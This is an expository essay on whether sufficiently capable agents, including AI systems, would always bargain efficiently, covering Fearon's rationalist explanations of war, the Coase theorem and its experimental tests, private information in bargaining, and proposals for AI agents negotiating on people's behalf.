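# Whether sufficiently capable agents would always bargain efficiently

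## What efficient bargaining means, and why capable agents might achieve it

In bargaining, parties who want different things look for an agreement that each prefers to having none. Economists and game theorists study it in wage talks, lawsuits, sales and wars, and more recently in dealings between artificial agents. Much of their work is about why bargaining fails. In a strike, the firm loses output and the workers lose pay. A war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. In both cases the parties could in principle have agreed to the eventual settlement at the start and avoided these losses. People don't always do this, but some writers on advanced AI think that more capable agents would do it far more often, and a few think that sufficiently capable ones would do it every time.

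An outcome is *efficient* (economists say Pareto-efficient) when no change would benefit one party without harming another. *Conflict* here means any costly way of settling a dispute without a deal, from a lawsuit to a war.

### A dispute over 100 units

Suppose that A and B both claim a resource worth 100. If they fight, each has a one-half chance of winning it, but the fighting itself leaves A worse off by 10 and B by 25, whoever wins. A therefore expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from a fight, and B expects 0.5 × 100 − 25 = 25. These are their *disagreement payoffs*, what each expects if they make no deal. A gains from any deal that gives it more than 40, and B gains from any deal that gives it more than 25, which leaves less than 75 for A. The *bargaining range*, the set of deals that both prefer to disagreement, therefore consists of the deals that give A between 40 and 75.

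The range is 35 wide, the sum of the two costs. The winner of a fight gets 100, but fighting costs the parties 35 in total, so together they expect only 65. A deal avoids that loss and lets them divide the full 100. Changing the odds shifts the range without changing its width. For example, if A won with probability 0.7, the range would run from 60 to 95. B's higher costs extend the range in A's favour, which weakens B's bargaining position even if no fight ever happens.

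Every deal in the range is efficient, whether A gets 41 or 74, because none of them wastes anything. Efficiency doesn't depend on whether the split is fair. A deal that gave A only 10 would also be efficient, but A would rather fight than accept it.

The point at which we apply the standard also matters. Suppose A fights and wins. A ends up with 90 and B with −25, but if B had handed the resource over, A would have had 100 and B would have had 0. The same holds with the names reversed if B wins. Judged after the facts are known (*ex post*), the fight was inefficient whoever won.

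The example assumes that neither party has *private information*, something that one knows and the other does not. Both know the odds and both sets of costs. It also assumes that each can make a *credible commitment*, a restriction on its own future conduct that the other has reason to believe it will keep. Without such a commitment from A, B might accept 50 today and have no reason to think that A won't attack next week.

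### Fearon's puzzle

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational parties would ever fight if a better deal always exists, and later writers have mostly kept his form of the question. In his example, two states dividing $100 can instead fight a war that costs each of them $20 and that each wins half the time. Each values the war at $30, so every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than fighting. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs A and B fractions *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of the prize, both sides prefer any share for A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to war. In Fearon's example, that range is 0.30 to 0.70.

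This algebra undercuts several familiar explanations of war. Scholars had often held that states fight when each expects to gain more than it loses, but A expects 40 from fighting and still prefers 45 without a fight. Others pointed to the lack of a world government, which explains why nothing stops states from fighting but not why they would choose an option that is worse for both. Fear of a rising rival is also inadequate on its own, because the rival would have every reason to make concessions to keep the peace while it is weak. Fearon argued that an adequate explanation has to identify what prevents the parties from finding or keeping a deal that both prefer to war.

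His result rests on three assumptions. One is that the parties can divide the prize finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. Fearon doubted that this assumption often fails, since parties can add money, link the dispute to other issues or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), adds that Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by giving up Sardinia and 1,200 talents.

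He also assumed that neither party likes gambling for its own sake. Suppose instead that A and B each value a share by its square, so that half the resource is worth only a quarter of the whole to them, and that their costs of fighting are still 0.10 and 0.25 on a scale where the whole is worth 1. A now demands at least about 63 units and B at least 50, so no division satisfies both. Both would still accept a coin toss for the entire resource, because it gives them the same odds as the fight without the costs. A coin toss also works when the prize can't be divided.

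This works only if the loser of the toss honours the result. Powell (2006) concluded that indivisible prizes aren't really a separate cause of war, and that such cases are commitment problems.

The remaining assumption is that A and B agree on the odds. If each felt sure of winning, A would expect 90 from a fight and B would expect 75, and no division of a prize worth 100 could satisfy them both. Fearon argued that there is only one true probability, and that two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of it. If they still disagree, that is a sign that one of them knows something the other doesn't.

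That left him with two main explanations for war between rational parties. They may hold private information and have reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal both prefer. He set aside leaders who act irrationally and leaders who shift the burden of war onto others, though he thought the latter very important in practice.

### The argument for efficiency

One can read Fearon's analysis as a list of handicaps, and then ask whether a sufficiently capable agent would suffer from any of them. The optimistic argument says no. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

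1. Some deal is better for every party than conflict.
2. Capable agents can learn enough about each other to find such a deal.
3. They can make the deal binding.
4. They can settle on one deal among the many that would do.
5. Searching, talking and calculating cost them little compared with what the deal saves.

The view has circulated more in online discussions of AI than in journals. One forum commenter argued that war wastes resources and happens only because the two sides hold different beliefs about the likely outcome, so sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. They would instead agree on each side's odds of winning and divide the resources in that proportion. Under this argument, A and B would get 50 each, which both prefer to fighting.

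Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI, has defended the more cautious claim that AIs will probably coordinate with one another much more easily than people can. His main mechanism is merging. Two AIs could replace their separate goals with a single weighted compromise, or jointly build a successor with that compromise as its goal and give it their resources. Once A and B have merged, they no longer have separate goals to fight over. How a war between them would have gone affects only the weights, since the party with better prospects can insist on a larger weight for its own goal.

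Some arguments that capable agents would bargain efficiently are nearly circular. If an agent that misses a mutual gain is by definition not rational, then rational agents never miss one, and the interesting question becomes whether any real agent, however intelligent, could be rational in that sense. Better arguments exist, and they depend on particular premises.

Fearon's result gives a reason to expect that a deal exists, with the coin toss covering awkward cases. Capable agents might also learn enough about each other because software can be inspected in ways that human bodies and institutions can't. Clifton, who is mostly critical of the optimists, grants in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broadly human-level or greater abilities) could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts examine the copies. They might also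 commit to a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

A mathematical result supports the premise that agents can bind themselves. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that play this game after reading each other's source code. Using the logic of provability, they built programs that cooperate with each other even when their code differs, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. So two agents can have good reason to trust each other without a court or a shared history, provided that the code they read is the code that runs.

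Agents of this sort can also reach deals more flexibly. *Taboo "equilibrium"*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes bargaining agents as programs that take information about the other agent's program as input. Such an agent can base its demands on that information, so it doesn't have to choose between making a rigid demand and giving in to whoever committed first.

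The premise about costs comes from an older idea in economics, the Coase theorem, which holds roughly that parties with clear rights and no transaction costs will bargain their way to an efficient outcome. Machines that read, draft and calculate quickly seem to bring those costs closer to zero.

A further argument supports all five premises. Designers can try out many more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, and agents that don't waste resources fighting each other should have an advantage over agents that do. Competition would then tend to favour good coordinators. But competition also rewards agents that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing their share, which weakens the argument.

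DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, answers such claims by examining what he calls the "mock fight" deal, in which each side receives a share proportional to its chance of winning. An agent offered this deal may suspect the other of bluffing about its chances and have no objective way to check. Even when the deal is better than a real fight, it is one of several possible improvements, so each side has a motive to hold out for one it prefers.

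### Where the premises can fail

The fullest opposing analysis is a taxonomy from a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni. They define an outcome as costly conflict if there is another outcome that all the agents involved prefer. They assume that agents maximise expected utility, meaning that each agent chooses whatever has the highest average payoff according to its own beliefs, and then explain how costly conflict could still occur. Several of their explanations use the idea of an equilibrium, a situation in which each agent correctly anticipates the others' strategies and responds as well as it can.

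| Cause of conflict | How it works | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that agents cannot or will not disclose | A fights because B will probably give in quickly, and is sometimes wrong | 2: learning enough |
| Inability to commit | A attacks now because B is growing stronger and cannot bind its future self | 3: making the deal binding |
| A prize that the parties can neither divide nor allot by chance | No available division lies in the range | 1: a better deal exists (3, on Powell's view) |
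| An inefficient equilibrium | Each agent settles for less because it expects the other to | 4: settling on one deal |
| Miscoordination | Each agent makes a firm demand in the hope that the other will yield | 4: settling on one deal |
| Fear of agents that punish cooperation | An agent refuses every deal in case its counterpart penalises the willing | 4: settling on one deal |
| Conflict-prone preferences, such as spite | Harm to the other side makes up for the agent's own losses | 1: a better deal exists |

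Clifton considers some of these causes less likely than others. He thinks agents who anticipate each other correctly are unlikely to coordinate on a bad equilibrium, and he calls the fear of cooperation-punishers implausible. He also thinks agents are unlikely to be so spiteful that every deal is no better for them than conflict. But milder spite still narrows the bargaining range, which makes the other causes more likely to do harm. Strictly speaking, conflict between agents who don't see it as a loss is not inefficient.

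The table contains no objection to premise 5. The taxonomy covers agents who have already worked out their best course of action, so it has no row for the effort of working it out. Limits on computation appear only as an obstacle to disclosure, for instance when the only way to learn how willing a civilisation is to fight is to run computationally demanding simulations of it.

The argument that the list is complete is informal, and it concedes a lot to the optimists. Kalai and colleagues showed in 2010 that if agents with no private information can make commitments conditional on each other's commitments, and can randomise together, then they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if every equilibrium is inefficient, such agents must lack at least one of these abilities. If agents with these abilities also have private information,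 one of them may be reluctant to reveal its strength because the same disclosure would expose a secret weapon. But DiGiovanni and Clifton showed in 2022 that an efficient equilibrium always exists if an agent can disclose on condition that the other side first commits to a particular agreement and to not exploiting what it learns.

So it seems that technology could in principle supply what premises 2 and 3 require. How far it could do so in practice is a serious question, because Baliga and Sjöström report that when the parties hide their military strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if treaties bind perfectly. Their result assumes that a party can misstate its strength without being caught, which mutual inspection would change.

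The results just described don't establish premise 4, because they show only that an efficient equilibrium exists, and agents can fail to reach it. Fearon did not confront this difficulty because, as Clifton points out, he assumed that parties coordinate on an efficient equilibrium whenever there is one. Suppose A and B from the earlier example know everything. One reasonable rule divides the saved 35 equally, which gives A 57.5. Another divides the resource equally, which gives each of them 50. If A insists on the first rule and B on the second, A demands 57.5 and B demands 50, for a total of 107.5 units out of 100, although each demand alone is well within the range.

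Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that greater intelligence doesn't remove this problem. Different rules favour different parties, so the parties can bargain over which rule to use, and over how to choose it. He allows that many advanced agents might end this regress by reasoning together about which principles of division both sides could accept. But he questions whether training would produce agents disposed to do so, particularly when separate developers have trained them against different counterparts. The regress shows that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee efficient bargaining, but not how often capable agents would get stuck. People face the same regress and still settle most of their disputes.

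### Always, more often than people, or in the limit

Debates about bargaining between capable agents often combine claims that need different support. The strongest is that sufficiently capable agents *always* bargain efficiently, which a single realistic way for them to fail would refute. Another is that they would bargain *better than humans*, which could be true even if there were still plenty of conflict. Suppose that people fought over one in five disputes like the one between A and B, and AIs over one in fifty. The average loss per dispute would fall from 7 units to 0.7. But if the AIs' disputes were over stakes a hundred times as large, with costs in proportion, their average loss would be 70.

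DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he finds the usual arguments for this view overconfident. Someone who wants to know whether work on preventing AI conflict is worthwhile can accept his forecast and still care a good deal about the remaining risk.

The third claim is that inefficiency shrinks towards zero *in the limit* of capability. Some of Clifton's reasons for expecting conflict don't count against this claim, because they concern timing. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war before they can design transparent successors or inspect an opponent's workings. Even AGIs that could build such successors might put it off if the work were slow and a rival could use the delay to get ahead. Both problems could fade as the agents improve, but incompatible demands might persist, since an agent sometimes has to commit before it knows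 what others have committed to, however capable they all are.

Even if perfectly capable agents would not fight, it also doesn't follow that each step towards perfect capability brings less fighting. More capable agents might become better at both detecting lies and telling them. Clifton warns that small gains in the ability to commit could make conflict worse for a time, because agents whose threats are more believable have more reason to make them, and will have to carry some of them out. He bases this on internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, so it is best treated as a possibility.

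## The Coase theorem: its assumptions and its experimental tests

The premise that capable agents can bargain with very little difficulty goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which discusses harms such as smoke, noise and straying cattle. Economists in the tradition of Pigou thought that a factory whose smoke harmed its neighbours should pay for the damage, pay a tax or move elsewhere. Coase objected that such harms are reciprocal. Smoke harms the neighbours, but stopping it harms the factory, so someone has to decide which harm to allow.

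Coase then asked what would happen if the parties could bargain freely. In his main example, a cattle-raiser's third steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, keeping the steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it costs him the $3 he could have had. Under either rule, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3 on top of its other costs. Coase concluded that if transactions cost nothing, the parties will reach the result that maximises the value of production, whoever is liable.

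Coase had made a similar point in 1959 about radio frequencies, and economists at the University of Chicago thought it was a mistake. One of them, Stigler, later described an evening of argument that began with twenty votes for Pigou and one for Coase, and ended with all twenty-one for Coase. According to Medema's *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (2020), nobody actually voted, but Coase agreed that the story captured the mood.

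Stigler gave the result its name in a 1966 textbook, where he wrote that "under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal". His wording left out the condition that transactions cost nothing. Coase had called that condition "very unrealistic" and spent about two-thirds of his article on what happens without it, when people have to choose between imperfect markets, firms and regulators. As the legal economist Cooter pointed out, Coase never stated a theorem. Others extracted it from his examples and have disagreed ever since about what it assumes.

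### A factory and its neighbour

Suppose a factory's smoke does 100 units of damage a year to its only neighbour, and a filter costing 60 a year would stop it, saving 40 overall. If the neighbour has a legal right to clean air, the factory fits the filter, because buying the neighbour's consent to the smoke would cost at least 100. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the neighbour can pay it to fit the filter, and any payment between 60 and 100 leaves both better off. If the filter costs 130 instead, the smoke continues whoever holds the right.

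| | Filter costs 60 | Filter costs 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour has a right to clean air | Factory fits the filter at its own expense | Factory pays the neighbour between 100 and 130 and keeps emitting smoke |
| Factory has a right to emit smoke | Neighbour pays the factory between 60 and 100 to fit the filter | No deal, and the smoke continues |

Medema separates two claims that people often treat as one. The *efficiency claim* is that the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the right, and the *invariance claim* is that they will reach the same outcome in either case. Both claims hold in the table, since the factory makes the same decision about the filter within each column. The law still matters a good deal to the parties, because with the cheaper filter and a payment of 80, giving the right to the factory makes it 80 richer and the neighbour 80 poorer.

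The example works because it meets several conditions. Someone clearly holds the right, since otherwise the parties wouldn't know who had to pay whom. The group of people who can claim payment also has to be closed to newcomers. If anyone could set up a smoky workshop next door and ask for money to shut it down, people would do so for profit, as critics of Coase predicted. In 1959 Coase had excluded spending meant only to establish a claim, but he didn't repeat the exclusion in 1960.

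Contracts must also be enforceable, because a neighbour who pays 80 in January needs to know that the filter will still be running in June. Transactions must cost little or nothing. If lawyers and inspections cost 50, that is more than the 40 a deal would save, so a factory with the right to emit smoke keeps emitting it. And both parties must know that the damage is 100 and the filter costs 60.

The invariance claim also requires that wealth not affect the result. Suppose the neighbour would refuse any offer below 100 to put up with the smoke, but has only 50 a year to spend. The neighbour keeps the air clean if they have a right to clean air, but otherwise can't afford the filter and lives with the smoke. In both cases, there is no further deal that both sides would accept, so the efficiency claim holds but the invariance claim fails. Medema's own version of the theorem therefore imposes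 strict conditions on preferences and ability to pay only for invariance. For efficiency, he requires rational parties and zero transaction costs, which he defines broadly enough to include clear rights and costless information.

### Whether anything could refute the theorem

If that broad definition counts every obstacle to agreement as a transaction cost, no failure to agree could count against the theorem. Suppose the filter costs 60, the factory holds the right, and the two sides fail to agree. A defender of the theorem can always reply that something must have made agreement costly. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, noted that some economists see the theorem as "a mere tautology".

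Whether the complaint is fair depends on how transaction costs are defined. Coase listed the costs of finding someone to deal with, stating terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. If those are the only transaction costs, the theorem is false, because parties could do all of these things for free and still fail to agree, for instance because each exaggerates in the hope of a better price. Later definitions were much broader. Dahlman counted every loss that results from imperfect information, and Allen argued that transaction costs must be whatever costs stop the theorem from applying. Such definitions protect the theorem from counterexamples, but it then predicts nothing about any particular dispute.

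Dixit and Olson (2000) described an extreme version called the "super Coase theorem", in which rational parties always reach an efficient outcome, however high their transaction costs are, because they stop bargaining only when the costs of continuing would exceed the gains. By this standard, if smoke pollution continues because lawyers are too expensive, the outcome still counts as efficient.

Medema replies that every provable theorem is a tautology, in the sense that its conclusion follows from its assumptions. He uses this one as a benchmark for finding which conditions the parties didn't meet when a bargain fails. That is a good defence of the theorem, but it doesn't help predict what advanced AIs will do. A prediction requires a list of transaction costs drawn up before anyone knows whether the deal failed, and a reason to think that the agents can reduce each of them. If the list is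 narrow, like Coase's, agents with very low transaction costs might still know too little about each other or be unable to settle on one deal among many. If the list is broad enough to include both of these problems, assuming "no transaction costs" assumes what the argument set out to prove.

### Dividing the gain

Cooter objected in 1982 that the parties may fail to agree on how to divide the 40 units that the filter saves. Both want the deal, but each can hold out for most of the gain. Coase thought such manoeuvring unimportant. In his world, as Medema puts it, nobody who finds a $100 bill with friends threatens to tear it up. Cooter thought the case for the opposite assumption, that the parties will never agree on how to divide the gain, was about as strong. He called this assumption the "Hobbes theorem".

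He also explained how sensible bargainers might fail. The demand that works best on average can be the wrong one for the opponent a party actually meets. For example, a neighbour who has found that most factories settle for 65 may refuse to pay more, and then meet a factory that has found that most neighbours pay 95. Neither has made a mistake, given its experience. Another economist, Hirshleifer, thought that real people fall somewhere between the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. If he is right, theory alone can't show how often agreement fails.

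Farrell objected that free bargaining can fail when people lack information about each other's relevant characteristics. Suppose the filter costs 10 at half of all factories and 60 at the other half. The factory has the right to emit smoke and knows its own cost. The neighbour doesn't know that cost and can make a single final offer. An offer just above 60 always succeeds and gains the neighbour about 40. An offer just above 10 gains about 90 but succeeds only half the time, so it is worth about 45 on average. The neighbour therefore makes the low offer, and half the time the smoke continues even though a filter would have produced a net gain of 40. A factory whose filter costs 60 can't solve this by saying so, because the neighbour knows that a factory whose filter costs 10 would make the same claim.

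If the neighbour had the right to clean air instead, the factory would fit the filter in both cases. So with private information, the legal rule affects the outcome as well as who pays for it. McKelvey and Page put forward a general version of this result for two-party bargaining in 1999 and published a proof in 2002. They built on the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows when private information makes fully efficient trade impossible. In their version, both of Coase's claims fail, because even the best equilibrium is inefficient and favours whoever holds the right. There is too much pollution when polluters hold it and too little when their victims do.

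Economists have designed rules that give people an incentive to reveal what they know. But as Medema reports, Farrell pointed out that such rules need some central direction. Coase's argument had been attractive largely because it seemed to make such direction unnecessary.

### Three or more parties

Coase's examples involve two parties who are already talking. With more people, some may prefer to stay out of the negotiation. In Dixit and Olson's two-stage model, each person first decides alone whether to join, and those who join then bargain perfectly.

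Suppose ten neighbours would each gain 30 from a filter that costs 100, for a net gain of 200. If four of them join to buy it, they pay 25 each and come out 5 ahead. The other six come out 30 ahead, since nobody can stop them breathing the cleaner air, so everyone would rather be one of the six. If fewer than four join, the filter would cost them more than they would gain, so they don't buy it. There are equilibria in which exactly four join, but the neighbours have no obvious way to decide which four. If they instead all join with the same probability, set so that joining and staying out are equally good, that probability is about 13 percent, and at least four join only about 3 percent of the time.

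No one in this example pays anything to negotiate. The neighbours could agree that nothing happens unless all ten sign, which would remove the temptation to stay away. But if only nine signed, they would still gain by going ahead, so the tenth has little reason to believe the threat unless the others can commit to it. Medema accepts that the theorem fails unless the parties can exclude those who don't pay. Some of its defenders call staying away a "voluntary transaction cost", which brings back the problem of defining transaction costs.

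Aivazian and Callen (1981) found a difficulty that arises even when everyone is at the table. In their example, firms A and B have the right to pollute and their pollution harms firm C. Different combinations of the three could earn these amounts:

| Firms acting together | Profit |
|---|---|
| A alone | $3,000 |
| B alone | $8,000 |
| C alone | $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
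| B and C | $36,000 |
| All three | $40,000 |

The efficient arrangement includes all three firms. C could achieve it by paying A $3,000 and B $8,000 to shut down. But A could then offer B $8,300 to work with it instead, and keep $6,700. C could respond by offering B $8,400 to leave A, and so on.

Starting from a different split wouldn't help. To keep every pair from breaking away, A and B must get at least $15,000 between them, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These minimums add up to $82,000 and count each firm twice, so the three firms would need at least $41,000 in total, but they have only $40,000. In game theory, the *core* is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving, and here it is empty. Costless negotiation makes the problem worse because the firms can always make another offer.

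Coase replied in 1981 that the firms would eventually see that they were better off together, or would sign contracts with penalties for leaving. Other critics pointed out that the example depends on A and B earning $4,000 more as a pair than separately. Without the extra $4,000, the pairs would need only $39,000 and the core would not be empty. With it, A and B would presumably have merged already, leaving C only one party to bargain with. Robson calculated that the theorem would hold five-sixths of the time if all payoffs were equally likely, so the problem is real but arises only in fairly special cases. When Aivazian, Callen and McCracken tested the problem in the laboratory in 2009, they found that bargaining often cycled when the core was empty, and that efficiency fell.

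### Laboratory tests

In the best-known early test, Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) made one subject the "controller", who could choose alone among outcomes that paid the subjects different amounts, while the other could offer money for a different choice. In one version the controller could take $12 without the other's consent, but the best joint outcome paid $14 in total. This setup met most of the theorem's conditions, with a clear right, an enforceable agreement and free discussion. In these experiments and a further set in 1986, Hoffman and Spitzer varied how much the subjects knew about each other's payoffs and how many took part.

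When subjects had full information, roughly 95 percent of these bargains were efficient, and groups of up to 38 did about as well as pairs. Efficiency fell modestly when subjects knew only their own payoffs, though they could reveal them to each other. A later experiment with Coursey used a physical harm, in which the losing subject might have to hold a foul-tasting liquid in the mouth for 20 seconds. The subjects chose the efficient outcome in 38 of 40 trials. These results count against the Hobbes theorem, at least among students with small stakes. They don't test Dixit and Olson's argument, because the experimenters had already brought the subjects together to bargain.

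Many pairs split the $14 into $7 each, so the controller accepted $5 less than they could have had without a deal. A controller who cared only about money would never have agreed to that. The subjects may have been efficient because they weren't bargaining very hard. When the experimenters made subjects feel that they had earned the controller's position, most of this generosity disappeared. The 95 percent figure includes the 1986 experiments, some of which used earned rights, so generosity probably doesn't explain all of the efficiency.

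Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested whether owning a thing changes how much people value it. They gave coffee mugs to a random half of a group of students and opened a market. Since chance had decided who got a mug, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, but none of the four rounds had more than four trades. Owners typically wanted about twice as much for a mug as the other students would pay. The same students had traded tokens with a fixed cash value about as often as theory predicted, so the procedure didn't explain the shortage of mug trades. Psychologists call this reluctance to give up what one owns the *endowment effect*.

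If owners really do value their mugs more, the missing trades would have produced few mutual gains. Medema notes that someone who judges outcomes by the parties' own preferences would then have no reason to object. The experiment is mainly evidence against the invariance claim, because the mugs tend to stay with the people who were randomly given them. Plott and Zeiler later argued that the subjects had misunderstood the task. Tunçel and Hammitt reviewed many such studies and concluded that the gap between buying and selling prices is real, larger for environmental and health goods, and smaller among experienced traders. An AI agent might not share this human attachment at all, unless it faithfully represented an owner who did.

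McKelvey and Page (2000) varied what bargainers knew, giving them private information, and tested whether the outcome depended on who held the right. They found "substantial" departures from neutrality and more frequent breakdowns, in line with their theoretical result. In an earlier experiment, Schwab also found that outcomes leaned towards the right-holder. Harrison and colleagues, however, found considerable support for the efficiency claim in 1987, even though payoffs were private. Medema concludes that experiments with private information have mostly matched the pessimistic theory.

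Direct bargaining has a worse record outside the laboratory. Farnsworth (1999) studied 20 nuisance cases in which a court had awarded one side a right and bargaining should have been easy. The lawyers told him that the parties had not tried to negotiate after the judgment in any of the cases. They blamed bad feeling and an unwillingness to exchange such rights for cash. The sample is small, and some of the courts may have given the right to whoever valued it more, leaving nothing to negotiate. But the lawyers thought the parties still wouldn't have bargained if the other side had won. Ellickson found more cooperation among ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, though they mostly ignored the law and relied on local custom. Such customs develop through long relationships, which newly created agents may not have.

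### Cheaper transactions between AI agents

If high transaction costs prevent many useful deals, AI agents that negotiate on people's behalf could make them possible. Shahidi and colleagues (2025) called this prospect a "Coasean Singularity". *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea that AI agents would drastically cut these costs and let self-interested parties make efficient agreements tailored to their circumstances.

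Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that everyone have an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them all the time. A delivery truck's agent would face a higher price for using a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay the residents or choose another route. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly and name a joint price.

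Savings like these would make a deal possible between the factory and neighbour whose lawyers would have cost 50, but they would help the ten neighbours much less. Krier thinks instant coalitions would solve the collective action problem, but an agent that serves its owner well may work out that the owner gains most by letting others pay. To prevent this, the residents would need a way to exclude those who don't join, or to bind everyone in advance. Agents that can form a coalition in a moment can also leave one just as fast, so their speed doesn't help when the core is empty.

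Krier deals more directly with private information. He suggests that when a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner could privately enter the least they would accept, and software would turn the answers into a single offer that pays everyone the same price. He argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating, because doing so risks the deal without raising the payout. That isn't true if every owner must agree and all receive the same price, because the price then has to match the highest minimum entered. The owner who enters it can raise the price by exaggerating, and may well try if the developer seems able to pay more. Krier also suggests taxing owners on the value they claim. That might work, but it changes the rules of bargaining rather than its cost, and someone has to impose the tax.

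Krier also grants that someone still has to decide who starts with each right, and that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now. He relies on courts to enforce the agents' contracts. He accepts that rulers can't easily bind themselves not to abuse their power later, since no outside authority can hold them to a promise, though he thinks greater transparency would help.

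Wyse and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much enforcement matters. They had pairs of identical language models cross a small board by paying coloured chips, with each player holding colours that the other might need. In one version, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves but could break the promise. The researchers then let them negotiate contracts that the game enforced automatically. The six models tested, including the now dated GPT-4.1, cooperated poorly when one player could reach its goal alone and the other needed help. Contracts could improve cooperation beyond ordinary trading. Proposing a trade already had almost no transaction cost, so lower transaction costs don't explain the improvement. Enforcement probably does, although the contract stage also gave the players more chance to talk.

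Lowering the costs of bargaining can even hinder agreement. Medema mentions that free communication may make agreement less likely, because it makes threats easier to send. In an experiment Shogren published in 1998, bargainers had more incentive to conclude efficient deals when delay cost them more.

The theorem also assumes that something determines what each party gets if they don't agree. For the factory and its neighbour, a court does this. When two AIs or two states dispute a resource and no court has power over them, what each gets without a deal depends on the likely result of a fight, so either side can improve its position by arming before the talks begin. Faster negotiation might still prevent the fight, but it wouldn't recover what they had already spent on arming.

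## Private information and the incentive to misrepresent

In the dispute over 100 units, A knew that fighting would cost B 25. Suppose instead that only B knows its cost, and that A thinks it is 25 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. As before, each side wins half the time and fighting costs A 10. B then expects 25 from a fight if its cost is high and 45 if its cost is low. Game theorists call these two versions of B its *types*.

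A can make one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. Assume B accepts an offer equal to what it expects from fighting. Only offers of 25 and 45 make sense for A, since anything in between gives B more than 25 without persuading the low-cost type.

| A's offer to B | If B's cost is high (60%) | If B's cost is low (40%) | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | B accepts, A keeps 55 | B accepts, A keeps 55 | 55 |
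| 25 | B accepts, A keeps 75 | B fights, A expects 40 | 61 |

A therefore offers 25, and a fight follows 40 percent of the time. A knows that a fight with a low-cost B wastes 15 and that an offer of 45 would prevent it, but it can't tell which type it faces, and offering 45 to both would give the more common high-cost type 20 more than necessary. Compared with offering 45, offering 25 leaves A 6 better off and B 12 worse off on average. Fearon described the same trade-off between states, where a larger demand gains more if the other side gives way but makes war more likely. Under broad conditions, a state's best demand carries some risk of war unless its own costs of fighting are large.

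The gamble is worth taking whenever A puts the chance of a high cost above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Better information about B's cost can therefore make fights either rarer or more common. Suppose A learns to judge B's cost correctly nine times in ten. It then makes the low offer only when the evidence points to a high cost, and fights fall from 40 percent of disputes to 4 percent. But if the probability of a high cost had been 0.4 to begin with, A would always offer 45 without any evidence and never fight. With evidence that is right nine times in ten, A sometimes risks the low offer, and 6 percent of disputes end in a fight. This increase can persist until A's judgments are nearly perfect.

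### Why A doesn't believe B

B could announce that its cost is only 5, but A has no reason to believe this, just as the neighbour in Farrell's example had no reason to believe a factory that called its filter expensive. A high-cost B would make the same announcement to collect 45 instead of 25. Fearon proved more generally that when announcements cost nothing to make, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, unless A chooses among its demands at random. The risk of war is then the same as if B had said nothing.

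Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to talk this way whether or not it would fight. Three days before the warning, the German secretary of state had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, meanwhile, concealed how strongly he backed Austria so that Germany wouldn't look like the aggressor. Fearon thinks this may have kept Britain from seeing until late in the crisis that it needed to warn Germany more firmly.

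A signal is informative only if a less determined party would not want to send it. States signal resolve by mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. These actions often persuade because they raise the risk of war, which deters a reluctant state more than a determined one. A state may therefore risk a wasteful war to show that it is willing to fight.

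Parties can also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. If Japan could have shown this to the Russians, they might have made the concessions it wanted. But the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japan's army, and revealing Japan's war plans would have made them less likely to work.

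### Whether a different procedure would keep the peace

The fight between A and B depends partly on A's power to make a single final offer. Suppose an arbitrator proposes an equal split instead. A prefers 50 to the 40 it expects from fighting, and B prefers 50 to fighting whichever type it is, so both accept. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) showed that such a procedure always exists when the parties know the odds of victory and only their costs are private, because the arbitrator can divide the prize according to the odds.

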